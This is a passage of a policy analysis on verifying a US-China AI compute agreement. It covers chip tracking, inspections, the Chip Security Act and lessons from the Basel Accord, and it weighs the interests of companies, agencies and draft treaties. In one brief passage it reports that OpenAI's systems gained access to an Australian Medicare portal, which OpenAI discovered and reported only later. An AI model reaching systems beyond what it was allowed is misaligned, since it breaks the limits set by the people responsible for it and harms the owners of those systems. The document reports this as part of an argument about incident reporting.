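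The check costs little compared with the value of the chips. Avellar and Grunewald put the software at under $1 million and the network of servers at $2.5–12.5 million a year, while *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the same earlier study for a total of under $1 million over several years. But the check works only after a chip has been installed and connected to a network, so it can't be used on chips in transit or in a warehouse. A capable opponent could also interfere with the signals or steal the secret key that identifies the chip.

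A simpler check is to ask the owner to present some of the chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that officials pick serial numbers at random and require the owner to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. A compute agreement would need a more neutral location. If a share f of the chips is missing, requests for n chips will reveal the loss with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Suppose Corvia has delivered 25,000 chips to Meldan and 5% of them have been passed on illegally. Requesting just 45 chips would give a 90% chance of exposing the loss. If 1% were missing, it would take 230 chips for the same probability. Data centres regularly replace faulty chips, so the disruption would be small.

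Ordinary inspections also work if inspectors examine the equipment closely. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald recount the allegation that dummy servers took the place of the missing ones during an inspection. They recommend that inspectors check whether machines work.

### The US Chip Security Act

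Congress may soon make some of these checks compulsory for exported American chips. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee approved it on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). By November the Senate had put it into its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the final text. The act was not yet law on 4 December because Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

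The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the act becomes law to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose from several mechanisms, including inspections, company statements, and location checks based on response time. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice. The objection is sound because an owner who knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it.

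The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this. But on 30 November it announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can report the location of chips for government audits, so it is now hard to maintain that tracking is technically impossible.

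The act could support sanctions relief as well as enforcement. In the original bill, the US Congress' *Chip Security Act 2025*, the sponsors wrote that tracking could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to more countries. China is unlikely to benefit soon, because the same defence bill is to include the AI Overwatch Act, which aims to block sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, regardless of tracking.

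The act also leaves a large gap for a compute agreement, because it covers only chips that leave the United States. It would help Washington check on buyers abroad but would give Beijing no information about the chips in American data centres, so a mutual registry would need a separate law.

### Why undeclared chips become the weakest point

Satellites are the main way to find data centres without the host government's help. The 10-megawatt limit mentioned earlier depends on cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs large water-cooled plants that look out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten take the limit from a single study, in which a program that classifies satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed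 all four below it. Four misses are weak evidence for the limit, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

The sales records are more complete, and Epoch AI used them to trace all but 4.5 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips. About 1.1 million of the untraced chips are in China, and the other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these and leave about a million unaccounted for, which is a very rough upper limit on how many chips anyone could hide.

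A threshold of 10²⁶ operations gives inspectors some chance of finding a hidden site, because one with 10,000 chips would have to run for 290 days. Throughout that time, its owner would have to keep the secret from the electricity company, suppliers and staff. With a threshold of 10²⁴, 100 chips in one container could complete a forbidden run in the same time. Inspectors would also have far more possible sites to consider. There were an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts in 2023, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity as 100 chips do.

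The other two tasks do not become harder in the same way, since inspectors can monitor and track each chip whatever the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first. Inspectors cannot rule out even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the owners actively conceal them. The threshold is also likely to fall as algorithms improve, and one of the proposed agreements already sets its limit at 10²⁴.

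Nuclear inspectors once checked mainly what a government had declared. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the IAEA's early reliance on inspecting individual facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency has since based its inspections on everything it can learn about a country. For AI, this information would include purchase records, electricity data and interviews with engineers.

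Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking chips rather than searching for buildings, partly because several small data centres may be able to train a model together. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if inspectors track every new chip, they have to search for hidden ones only once, when a state joins the agreement. A registry is therefore worth starting before the governments agree on anything else, because each year without one adds to the chips that inspectors would later have to find.

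### Inspection and secrecy

Inspectors need a company's code and data to re-run part of its training. A rival would pay a great deal for these, and in a military project they are state secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states often forgo agreements that would benefit both sides because inspections thorough enough to reveal cheating would also reveal too much about the inspected state's defences.

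Suppose Corvia wants to deter a violation worth 30 to Meldan. With the earlier values, it has to detect violations with a probability of at least one third. Meldan stands to gain 6 from the agreement, which is the relief of 10 less the 4 that its inspectorate costs. If Corvia's inspectors may only count chips, they detect violations with a probability of 0.1, and Meldan loses secrets worth 1. If they may read everything, the probability rises to 0.8 but the secrets are worth 8. Corvia rejects the first arrangement and Meldan the second, so there is no agreement, although both would gladly accept a method that detected half of all violations at a cost of 3. (The numbers are again illustrative.)

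*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a method for checking compliance. While a Meldan company trains a model, its equipment records a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, for each piece of software and data. Corvia receives only these codes, which reveal nothing about the contents. If anyone later substitutes different data, the codes will not match. The two governments also jointly build a data centre that both have inspected and neither controls. The company later sends its real data there, a program checks that the data match the codes and tests whether the training obeyed the rules, and both governments learn only the result.

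The codes could come from the AI chips. Nvidia's H100 already has "confidential computing", a protected area that hides a running program's data from the machine's owner. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, current versions do not work across many chips at once, whereas a frontier run uses thousands. Nvidia designed the feature to protect cloud customers from one another, not to withstand a government with physical possession of the chips and a specialised laboratory.

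Beijing would also have to trust that American chips contained no hidden functions, as Washington would with Huawei chips. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. They see more promise in separate devices that record network traffic between chips, because factories with older technology can make them and both governments could examine them or build them together. Nobody has yet shown what such devices would cost on a large scale.

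*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining six independent sources of evidence so that no single one has to be perfect. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but they depend on employees who dare to speak up.

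Some of the proposed devices could also switch chips off remotely. If Corvia gave up its export ban but could disable every chip it had sold to Meldan, it would have replaced one unilateral measure with a faster one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the political objection to remote disablement more serious than the technical one, because a few chip-producing states would hold that power. Disabling chips could require the consent of several governments, but nobody has designed such a system in detail. Meldan would be wise to insist on monitoring devices that can only report and cannot disable chips.

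Governments can also reduce the conflict without new technology. Harack and colleagues advise them to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that later visits reveal less. A narrow test also helps, as it did with the audit inspections in Hong Kong. Letting a foreign inspector count the chips in a building is much easier than letting one find out what was trained on them.

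### How long would verification take to build?

| Source | What it covers | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Avellar and Grunewald | Location, buyers and declared use of exported chips | About one year |
| Scher and Thiergart | Physical inspections | Immediately |
| Scher and Thiergart | One design for a secure processor added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test |
| Harack and colleagues | Separate monitoring devices | Perhaps several months |
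| Harack and colleagues | Rules on what data centres compute | A few years; their forecast assumes five years of serious effort |
| Baker and colleagues | Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Little preparation |
| Baker and colleagues | Technical methods | No date; substantial research first |
| *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Counters of operations built into chips | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years to spread |

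The estimates differ mainly because they concern different tasks. Avellar and Grunewald want to catch smugglers, and a method is useful to them if it makes smuggling more expensive. The others mostly consider a government trying to deceive inspectors. Putting counters built into chips in place would take a total of five and a half to eight years, because most chips in use would first have to be replaced. By then the supplier states may have lost much of their leverage.

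The shorter estimates depend on money and political support. Harack and colleagues say that their estimate of a few years assumes a serious effort. The estimate of several months for separate devices covers designing, building and installing them, but leaves little time for two suspicious governments to argue over every component. It is probably safer to allow five years to develop a way of checking what large data centres compute without exposing secrets, and nobody can say how well that method would withstand a determined state.

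Corvia can check much of what Meldan has to do in the staged exchange without waiting for any of this. It can compare the register of large data centres with satellite images, accompany the inspectors on their first visits, and watch them cut the power to a data centre in a demonstration. Each check shows that Meldan has built its enforcement capacity, but not that Meldan uses it once the visitors have left. Corvia would need evidence of such use before it gave up the ban for good.

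Corvia could still license chips in the meantime, in batches small enough that it could bear the loss if Meldan misused them. A batch of 25,000 chips would take about 116 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Monthly random visits would have about a 98% chance of finding the run in that time, if the chips stayed together and the inspectors could recognise the run. Four batches in one building would cut the time to 29 days and the chance to 61%. Inspections would therefore have to become more frequent as deliveries accumulated, or Meldan would have to keep the batches in separate data centres linked only by slow connections.

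## How do the interests of regulators and companies differ?

Inspections and chip deliveries depend on people inside Corvia and Meldan, some of whom would lose from an agreement. Bank regulation is a well-documented example of how such people shape an international rule. In the Basel Accord of 1988, the central bank governors of twelve countries agreed that international banks must hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, adjusted for risk. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors or the state lose anything. Regulators want banks to hold more capital because it makes failures rarer, but bankers often want to hold less because extra capital can lower shareholders' returns.

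### How American banks came to want a foreign rule

The accord grew out of a debt crisis. According to Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*, the nine largest American commercial banks had lent Mexico, Argentina and Brazil an amount equal to 140% of the banks' capital. When those countries could not service their loans, the US government asked Congress for $8.4 billion so that the International Monetary Fund could lend to them. Congress agreed but wanted stricter rules for the banks in return. The banks objected that they already faced tough competition from Japanese banks, and that higher requirements at home would put them at a greater disadvantage.

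Congress passed the International Lending Supervision Act in November 1983. Section 908, now in Title 12 of the U.S. Code, requires American regulators to set minimum capital levels for banks. If a bank falls short, regulators can treat this as an unsafe practice, order it to follow a plan for raising capital, and refuse to approve projects that would reduce its capital further. The section also instructs the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary to encourage other major banking countries to strengthen their banks' capital.

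Section 908 does not make higher requirements at home conditional on completing an international agreement, although Oatley writes that Congress linked the two. It gave regulators immediate power over American banks and asked only for encouragement abroad. The regulators set a uniform minimum in 1985, before they had any foreign partner. The United States built its enforcement capacity first, mainly because its own banks were in danger.

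In January 1987 American regulators and the Bank of England published a joint proposal for capital rules. New York and London were the main centres of international banking, and the proposal implied that foreign banks might have to meet the same standard to do business there. A large Japanese bank could hardly stay out of both cities. The other members of the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the main financial countries, joined a common proposal that December. The committee settled the final text in July 1988 and gave banks until the end of 1992 to comply. According to Caesar's *Capital-Based Regulation and U.S. Banking Reform*, the Federal Reserve adopted the standard in March 1989.

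The 8% applied in full to an ordinary company loan, so a bank that lent a company $100 million needed $8 million of capital. It needed $4 million for the same amount of mortgages, $1.6 million for a loan to a bank in a rich country, and nothing for a loan to that country's government.

### Did the accord make banking safer or Japanese banks weaker?

Singer (2004) observes in *Capital Rules* that some financial regulators campaign for international standards while others resist them. He treats a regulator as the agent of a legislature that can punish it for two kinds of failure. Legislators blame the regulator for being too lax if banks collapse, and for being too strict if banks lose business to foreign competitors. A regulator that can satisfy both demands by itself does not need foreign partners. Regulators seek an international rule when a crisis or new foreign competition prevents them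 from meeting both demands alone.

Suppose, as a simplified example with illustrative numbers, that legislators will intervene if the regulator requires banks to hold less than 7% capital, or over two percentage points more than foreign rivals must hold. If the rivals must hold 3%, the regulator cannot avoid intervention, because its requirement would have to be at least 7% and at most 5%. If an agreement raises the rivals' requirement to 8%, the regulator can choose any level from 7% to 10%. The regulator therefore gains from the agreement even if it cares little about the safety of foreign banks.

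Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue instead that American politicians wanted to satisfy voters who were angry with the banks without making the banks pay for it, so they proposed a rule that would move income from Japanese banks to American ones. The paper argues that the accord offered no joint gains, and that other countries agreed only after the United States used its power in financial markets to remove the status quo as an option.

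Later events partly support Oatley and Nabors. Japanese banks' share of commercial and industrial loans in the United States fell from about 18% in late 1991 to less than 14% by early 1998, partly because of the capital rules. But the rules became so hard to meet because the Japanese stock market had fallen and many loans had gone bad, which American negotiators could not have counted on in 1987. Japan had also won the right to count part of the unrealised gains on its banks' shareholdings as capital, which made the 8% requirement much easier to meet before the crash. The redistribution was therefore probably smaller at the start than Oatley and Nabors's account suggests.

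The two accounts are also fairly compatible. Singer explains why an American regulator wanted a foreign rule, while Oatley and Nabors explain why Japan accepted one. For compute, they imply different ways Beijing might come to agree. On Singer's account, Beijing might want an agreement for its own reasons, if a serious AI accident made its regulators look lax while its companies complained about American competition. On Oatley and Nabors's account, Washington would have to leave China worse off without an agreement, so it would be unwise to lift the chip controls before China had signed.

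*The International Politics of Harmonization* (Simmons, 2001) offers a third account, based on whether other countries have their own reasons to copy the rules of the dominant financial centres, and whether those centres suffer if they do not. Quillin reports that over 100 countries had implemented the Basel rules by the late 1990s, although the accord had no enforcement mechanism. Depositors and lenders prefer a bank with a recognised level of capital, so compliance has some commercial value. A company that stays below a compute threshold gets a weaker model, and few customers would pay it extra for that. A compute rule is therefore less likely to spread by imitation.

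Countries that adopted the accord also did not always enforce it. Chey studied Japan, South Korea and Taiwan and found that South Korea's compliance was cosmetic at first and became more effective later, while Taiwan's weakened.

### Did any state renounce a sanction?

No state renounced a sanction as part of the Basel Accord. The pressure on foreign banks in 1987 was an implied threat, so the United States and Britain had no sanctions to lift when the other countries joined. They also did not rule out threatening foreign banks again. Section 908 is still in force, including its instruction to encourage other governments.

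In 1991, three years after the accord, the United States gave itself more power over foreign banks. Caesar notes that the Federal Reserve decided to expand its authority over them after the scandal at the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which had built up a hidden relationship with an American bank. A law Congress passed that December generally required the Federal Reserve to find that a foreign bank's home authorities supervised the whole bank before letting the bank open an American branch. This capacity-first rule makes access to the American market depend on another state's inspectors. In 1996 Congress relaxed the rule slightly, letting the Federal Reserve admit a bank whose home authorities were still working towards such supervision.

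The accord therefore supports building enforcement at home before seeking a common rule, but it provides no evidence about when it is safe to give up unilateral measures.

### What do American developers want?

American AI companies are under pressures like those on the banks in 1983, but no federal regulator is caught between those pressures. CAISI, the federal testing centre, has no power to stop a training run, so people complain to Congress and the White House instead of blaming CAISI. For Singer's mechanism to work for AI, Congress would probably first have to give an agency a duty that the agency cannot fulfil alone.

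Some of the demand for international rules comes from inside the companies. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By "automated AI development" they mean AI research carried out by AI systems. They signed as individuals, so the letter did not commit their employers.

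The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, finds some empirical support for the letter's claim that such automation is close, but objects that the letter does not justify its claims and that "pacing" could describe many different policies. IFP proposes setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. Once a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips to safety work or to new applications of existing models. The company could still keep all its chips and run them at full capacity, so a foreign inspector could not verify compliance by counting chips alone.

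IFP lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, among those who have suggested they would support managing the pace of development. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. A company loses little by hosting evaluators even if its rivals have none, but it could lose customers and staff by slowing down alone, so it makes sense that neither company promised to slow down.

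On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Mandatory rules would also bind its competitors, and one national standard would be easier for a large company to follow than a different law in each state. These advantages make OpenAI's support weaker evidence that the rules would be burdensome enough to matter, though they don't show that its concern about safety is insincere.

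Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. According to ETV Bharat, he implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns. Self-interest could have led him to either position. A company behind the leaders might oppose a rule that fixes the current ranking, but a limit on the most advanced models should slow the leaders first and help Meta catch up. Much would depend on whether the rule limited the size of models or the speed of progress.

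People can also support pacing without supporting sanctions relief. IFP recommends using the dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare verification measures. In the same report, it recommends closing gaps in the chip controls and tightening controls on chipmaking equipment to give the United States more time and leverage. Amodei likewise wanted to keep chips from adversaries until they accepted terms set by a coalition of democracies. If developers with this view shaped American policy, Beijing would get a serious offer of talks but have very little prospect of getting chips.

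### Nvidia between two governments

Nvidia has the clearest interest in relief from export controls. Its data-centre business brought in $89 billion of its $96.2 billion revenue in the quarter to 26 July 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026). In May 2025 Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years.

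A small staged exchange would add little to Nvidia's revenue. If Corvia licensed 100,000 chips a year at an illustrative price of $25,000 each, the seller would earn $2.5 billion, about as much as Nvidia's data-centre business earns in two and a half days. Nvidia would therefore support the exchange mainly as a way to reopen the whole market, and might press Washington to skip steps.

Nvidia's position on location checks is more complicated. It would lose Chinese customers if they feared that Washington could disable their chips, but it may lose export licences if Washington cannot find out where the chips are. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. Within a week its security chief, David Reber, published a blog post arguing that Nvidia's chips had no kill switches or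 backdoors and should never have them. The company's Fleet Intelligence software helps meet Washington's demand for location information, but Beijing remains suspicious. Nvidia has a commercial reason to prefer monitoring that can report on chips but cannot disable them, and Meldan should want the same.

Nvidia's leadership changed during this argument. Its board accepted Jensen Huang's resignation on 11 November 2026, and neither its US securities filing nor its press release gives a reason, according to The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026). A few days earlier, the board had opened an investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. The board said it had no reason to believe that national security or company secrets had been compromised. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive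 while the board looked for a successor.

In the release, Nvidia said it expected its operations and product plans to continue without interruption, and it did not mention export policy. Its commercial interest in China is the same as before, but it has lost the executive who argued its case to President Trump in person. Eighteen days after the announcement, it made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for specialised cloud companies abroad. Nvidia may have been trying to look cooperative while under suspicion, or it may have been following a plan that Huang had left behind.

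### Chinese companies and the governments they depend on

Chinese developers would also like more chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem had always been the ban on advanced chips, not money. Relief first is the best order for such a company, because under capacity first it would submit to inspections while it was still short of hardware and its American rivals were training on the newest chips.

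Chinese chipmakers have the opposite interest. The American ban protects Huawei from its strongest competitor in the Chinese market, and Huawei may lose a sale for every Nvidia chip that Washington licenses. Beijing has taken the chipmakers' side at least once, when it discouraged purchases of the H200. Relief is therefore worth less to the Chinese government than to DeepSeek. In the earlier condition, Meldan valued relief at 10 and its inspectorate cost 4. If the losses of Meldan's own chipmakers reduce the value of relief to 6, Meldan will build first only if the chance of relief is at least 0.67, up from 0.4. A bargain that offers China something other than chips, such as an end to restrictions on its companies' investments, might avoid this conflict.

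Local governments are likely to be the weakest part of Chinese enforcement. Provinces compete for investment, and officials who bring in growth tend to be promoted. Anhui has supported the AI company iFlytek as a regional champion, and Guizhou has based much of its economic strategy on data centres. An official who reported an unapproved training run might lose the province's most admired company.

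China faced this problem with air pollution. After Beijing announced a national plan in 2013, officials in industrial provinces such as Hebei under-reported emissions and delayed enforcement to protect their factories. Results improved when the central government sent its own inspectors, who did not depend on the local authorities. Similarly, in the campaign against pirate CD factories, inspectors were stationed in the plants only after local officials had let the plants reopen. In a compute agreement, Washington would have good reason to ask who employs the inspectors as well as how many there are.

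Central control can also make enforcement less reliable. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. They could overrule one of the country's most powerful firms, but an agency that acts so quickly on political instructions could also be told to stop enforcing a threshold. Foreign inspectors should therefore look for technical competence and open records, since they are unlikely to find an independent regulator.

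### Agencies that disagree

*US Foreign Policy and the Governance of Finance* argues that the United States cannot cooperate abroad on finance unless its own agencies, legislators and interest groups cooperate at home. These domestic groups cannot always prevent an agreement, but they can change its form. The Federal Reserve, for example, competes for authority with other American bank regulators, and a leading role on an international committee strengthens its position.

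American agencies have been pulling chip policy in different directions. The Treasury and the State Department helped draft the November 2026 restrictions, The Straits Times reports, although the Commerce Department runs the export control system. Three days after the rule came out, the heads of both departments that helped draft it sat beside Trump in Shenzhen as he told Xi that the two leaders would "never have a problem" while they were in charge. According to the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, officials in Beijing realise that divisions within the administration are driving the curbs, which gives them a reason to stay close to the president.

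These divisions make an American promise of relief harder to believe. Suppose, for illustration, that relief needs the consent of four actors, such as the president, Congress, the licensing agency and the security agencies, and that each will agree with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The probability that all four agree is 0.8⁴, or 0.41, just above the 0.4 that Meldan needs before it builds its inspectorate. With a fifth actor the probability falls to 0.33, and Meldan refuses. The real probability could be higher because the decisions would influence one another, as agencies often follow a determined president. Washington could also raise it by getting the approvals before Meldan starts.

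### What companies know before regulators do

All these actors depend on information that originates with the companies. In June 2026 OpenAI's systems gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it on 10 September.

The dates imply two delays. OpenAI took between 32 and 91 days to find out what had happened, depending on the exact days in June and August. It then took between 10 and 40 days to report it. Duties such as California's 15-day limit begin when a company discovers an incident, so they can shorten only the second delay. Faster discovery requires better internal monitoring, and an outside authority will rarely know enough to judge whether the company could have found out sooner.

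The reporting delay matters more for a compute threshold, because a company knows from the start that it is training a large model. Under the assumptions used earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips takes about 29 days, so a company that waited 40 days to report it would already have finished the model. The duty to report should therefore apply before a run starts, as it partly does in the EU. Regulators should also have some evidence independent of the company, such as electricity records.

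The delay also shows why the proposed incident channel between Washington and Beijing could create suspicion. A government that passes on news as soon as it receives it may still be more than two months late, and the other side cannot easily tell whether the company was slow or the government was hiding something. If both governments exchanged the dates on which each company discovered and reported an incident, they could at least see how much of the delay came from the company.

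### Who gains from each order, and who could block the next step?

The following table shows the order each actor would probably prefer and how that actor could obstruct the exchange. Most entries are inferences from the actors' interests, and companies in the same industry may differ.

| Actor | Order it probably prefers | How it could block relief | How it could block enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
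| American frontier developers | Capacity first in China | Lobby Congress against chip licences | Challenge American rules in court, report late |
| Nvidia | Relief first | Little reason to | Resist tracking, or delay it on technical grounds |
| American security agencies | Capacity first, or no relief | Write new rules, oppose licences | Refuse foreign inspectors on grounds of secrecy |
| Chinese developers | Relief first | Little reason to | Split up or hide training runs |
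| Chinese chipmakers | No relief, or as late as possible | Persuade Beijing to discourage imports | Keep production figures from inspectors |
| Chinese local governments | Relief first | Little reason to | Under-report, or warn companies of inspections |

If Meldan builds its enforcement capacity first, Corvia must then grant sanctions relief, which its developers and security agencies have strong reasons to stop. Corvia's chipmakers would be the main group supporting it. If relief comes first, Meldan must then begin enforcement, which its developers and local officials have strong reasons to delay. They would also be richer and better equipped than before, because the chips would have arrived. In either order, the second step depends on people who already have what they wanted, and the government that promised that step may be unable to deliver it even if it is sincere.

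### Regulatory capture

A company can also influence the regulator itself. Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the companies it supervises instead of the public. Lall (2009) blames capture for the failure of Basel II, the revision of the Basel rules that governments agreed in 2004. The original rules needed revising because they required no more capital for a loan to a start-up close to default than for one to the safest large company, which gave banks a reason to choose riskier customers who paid more interest. Oatley reports a Federal Reserve estimate that the securities banks used to get around the rules exceeded a quarter of the total assets of the ten largest American banks. But the revision let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed, and Lall argues that it became one of the underlying causes of the financial crisis that followed.

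This can happen without corruption. Large banks know more about their own risks than supervisors do, and some supervisors used to work for them. On the Basel Committee, regulators with experience in large banks have been especially likely to oppose a rule that their country's biggest banks disliked, while the views of smaller banks made no difference. Because the committee decides by consensus, a few such objections can weaken a rule for everyone.

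AI regulators would be at least as dependent on the companies. IFP recommends that CAISI lead a consortium with industry to develop verification technology. It is hard to see how CAISI could do this without the companies' chips and engineers, but the companies would then be helping to design the instruments used to check on them. IFP also warns against a regulatory system that concentrates power in a few companies or puts more cautious developers at a disadvantage. Commerce's agents lost the Megaspeed case after Nvidia's lawyers had contacted them, which is a further reason for concern, though it does not prove regulatory capture.

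Companies could also capture regulators by pushing for stricter rules. A large developer might ask for strict audits because it can afford them and a start-up cannot. Domestic rules could then be demanding and still serve the largest companies. A threshold as high as 10²⁶ FLOP limits this danger, because start-ups rarely use that much compute to train a model.

### Do companies bound at home want their rivals bound?

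American banks kept complaining after Congress tightened their rules, but their complaints became an argument for binding Japanese banks as well. The same could happen with AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a Corvian developer earns 10 when neither country has a threshold, 6 when only Corvia has one, and 9 when Meldan has one too. Once Corvia has passed its law, the developer can gain 3 by getting the rule extended to Meldan, so it has a reason to pay for research on verification and to support the negotiations.

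The developer would gain even more, 4, if the law were repealed. It will work for the foreign rule only if that is at least a third more likely to succeed than repeal. If the developer sees a 10% chance of repeal, an agreement needs a chance of just over 13%, and if it sees a 50% chance, the agreement needs 67%. Domestic enforcement therefore leads companies to support an agreement only when they expect the enforcement to last. The American banks had little hope of repeal in 1983, because their solvency was in doubt and public money was going to their debtors. American developers in late 2026 could reasonably hope that a president who opposes federal regulation would protect them from it.

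Walter's *The political economy of post-crisis regulatory response* gives a reason not to overstate the complaint about competitiveness. After the financial crisis, Switzerland, the United States and China all adopted stricter bank rules than Basel required, and he argues that domestic politics can sustain such a choice despite foreign competition and regulatory capture. China's case shows that Beijing sometimes binds its own companies more tightly than international agreements require. But Chinese banks did most of their business at home, whereas the government expects its AI companies to compete with American ones.

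A company may also want its rival to be bound without wanting it to have chips. Suppose the developer would earn 9 if Meldan accepted the threshold while the chip ban stayed in place, but only 7 if Meldan received chips in return. The developer would still support the whole bargain over being bound alone, which earns it 6. Once Meldan's inspectors are at work, however, it can earn 9 by persuading Corvia's legislature to stop the licences. The developer could then become the main opponent of the agreement's second step, even if it had done more than any other company to get the agreement signed.

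Corvia's government could reduce this danger by enacting the licences in the same law as the threshold, to take effect when Meldan passes a defined test. To stop relief, the developer would then have to win a vote rather than just prevent one from being held. The government could also allow its developers to train larger models only while deliveries continue, so that a company that blocked the licences would also limit its own training.

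## What order do the proposed US-China compute agreements set?

Researchers outside government have drafted several agreements that would bind AI companies in both countries. Almost all put domestic regulation or inspection before the benefits, so they are closer to capacity first than to relief first. They differ much more on sanctions. In some proposals, a state gets chips once it passes inspection. In others, members direct their export controls at non-members, and one proposal leaves export controls for the negotiators to decide.

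### Chips for countries that pass inspection

Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. A country would pass if its AI regulation met common standards. Certified countries could then refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The organisation could also require its members to maintain these barriers. A government would then have to impose sanctions on outsiders to protect its own access.

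O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) follows a similar order, with the United States and its allies as the first members. They would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and stop non-members from undermining either commitment. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement applies the idea most directly to the chip trade by tying chip imports to regulation that is inspected. He would start with domestic rules and then add an international agency to inspect them.

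Under such a scheme, a government in Meldan's position would at least know what it had to do and who would decide whether it had done it, which the Australia Group never settled. But the United States would also have to accept that decision, even if Congress wanted to block the licences.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed in 2025, is mainly about when limits begin. Developers above a compute threshold could keep working under audit, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause their work if the risks became unacceptable. Governments would have to agree in advance only on who may impose a ban. The institutes would need new powers to order pauses, since the American one, CAISI, examines models only with the developers' consent.

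### MIRI's draft treaty

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people at every cognitive task, to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a halt that might last decades. Members would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of California's. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored building.

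At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each chip, 16 chips would need almost five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only about 18 days to reach 10²². The limit on clusters therefore protects the ban well, but a small laboratory could cross the lower threshold unnoticed in an ordinary office. Inspectors would depend on its staff and on the treaty's other sources, such as whistleblowers and intelligence services, to catch it.

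MIRI recommends a phased start that begins with transparency and confidence-building, then adds verification methods, with commitments growing gradually. Police and intelligence agencies would locate existing chips while inspectors tracked new ones from the factory. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access to the chips until tamper-resistant monitoring devices are ready.

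The proposed agreements' export controls apply mainly to states outside the treaty. Members would not sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to these states, and could ban imports of their AI services. States that joined would get access to members' computing clusters for approved uses, and poorer ones would also get technical help. China would presumably stop being a target once it joined as a founding member. But it would have to keep its new chips in monitored buildings and could not use them for training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, so DeepSeek would benefit much less than if the export ban ended unconditionally.

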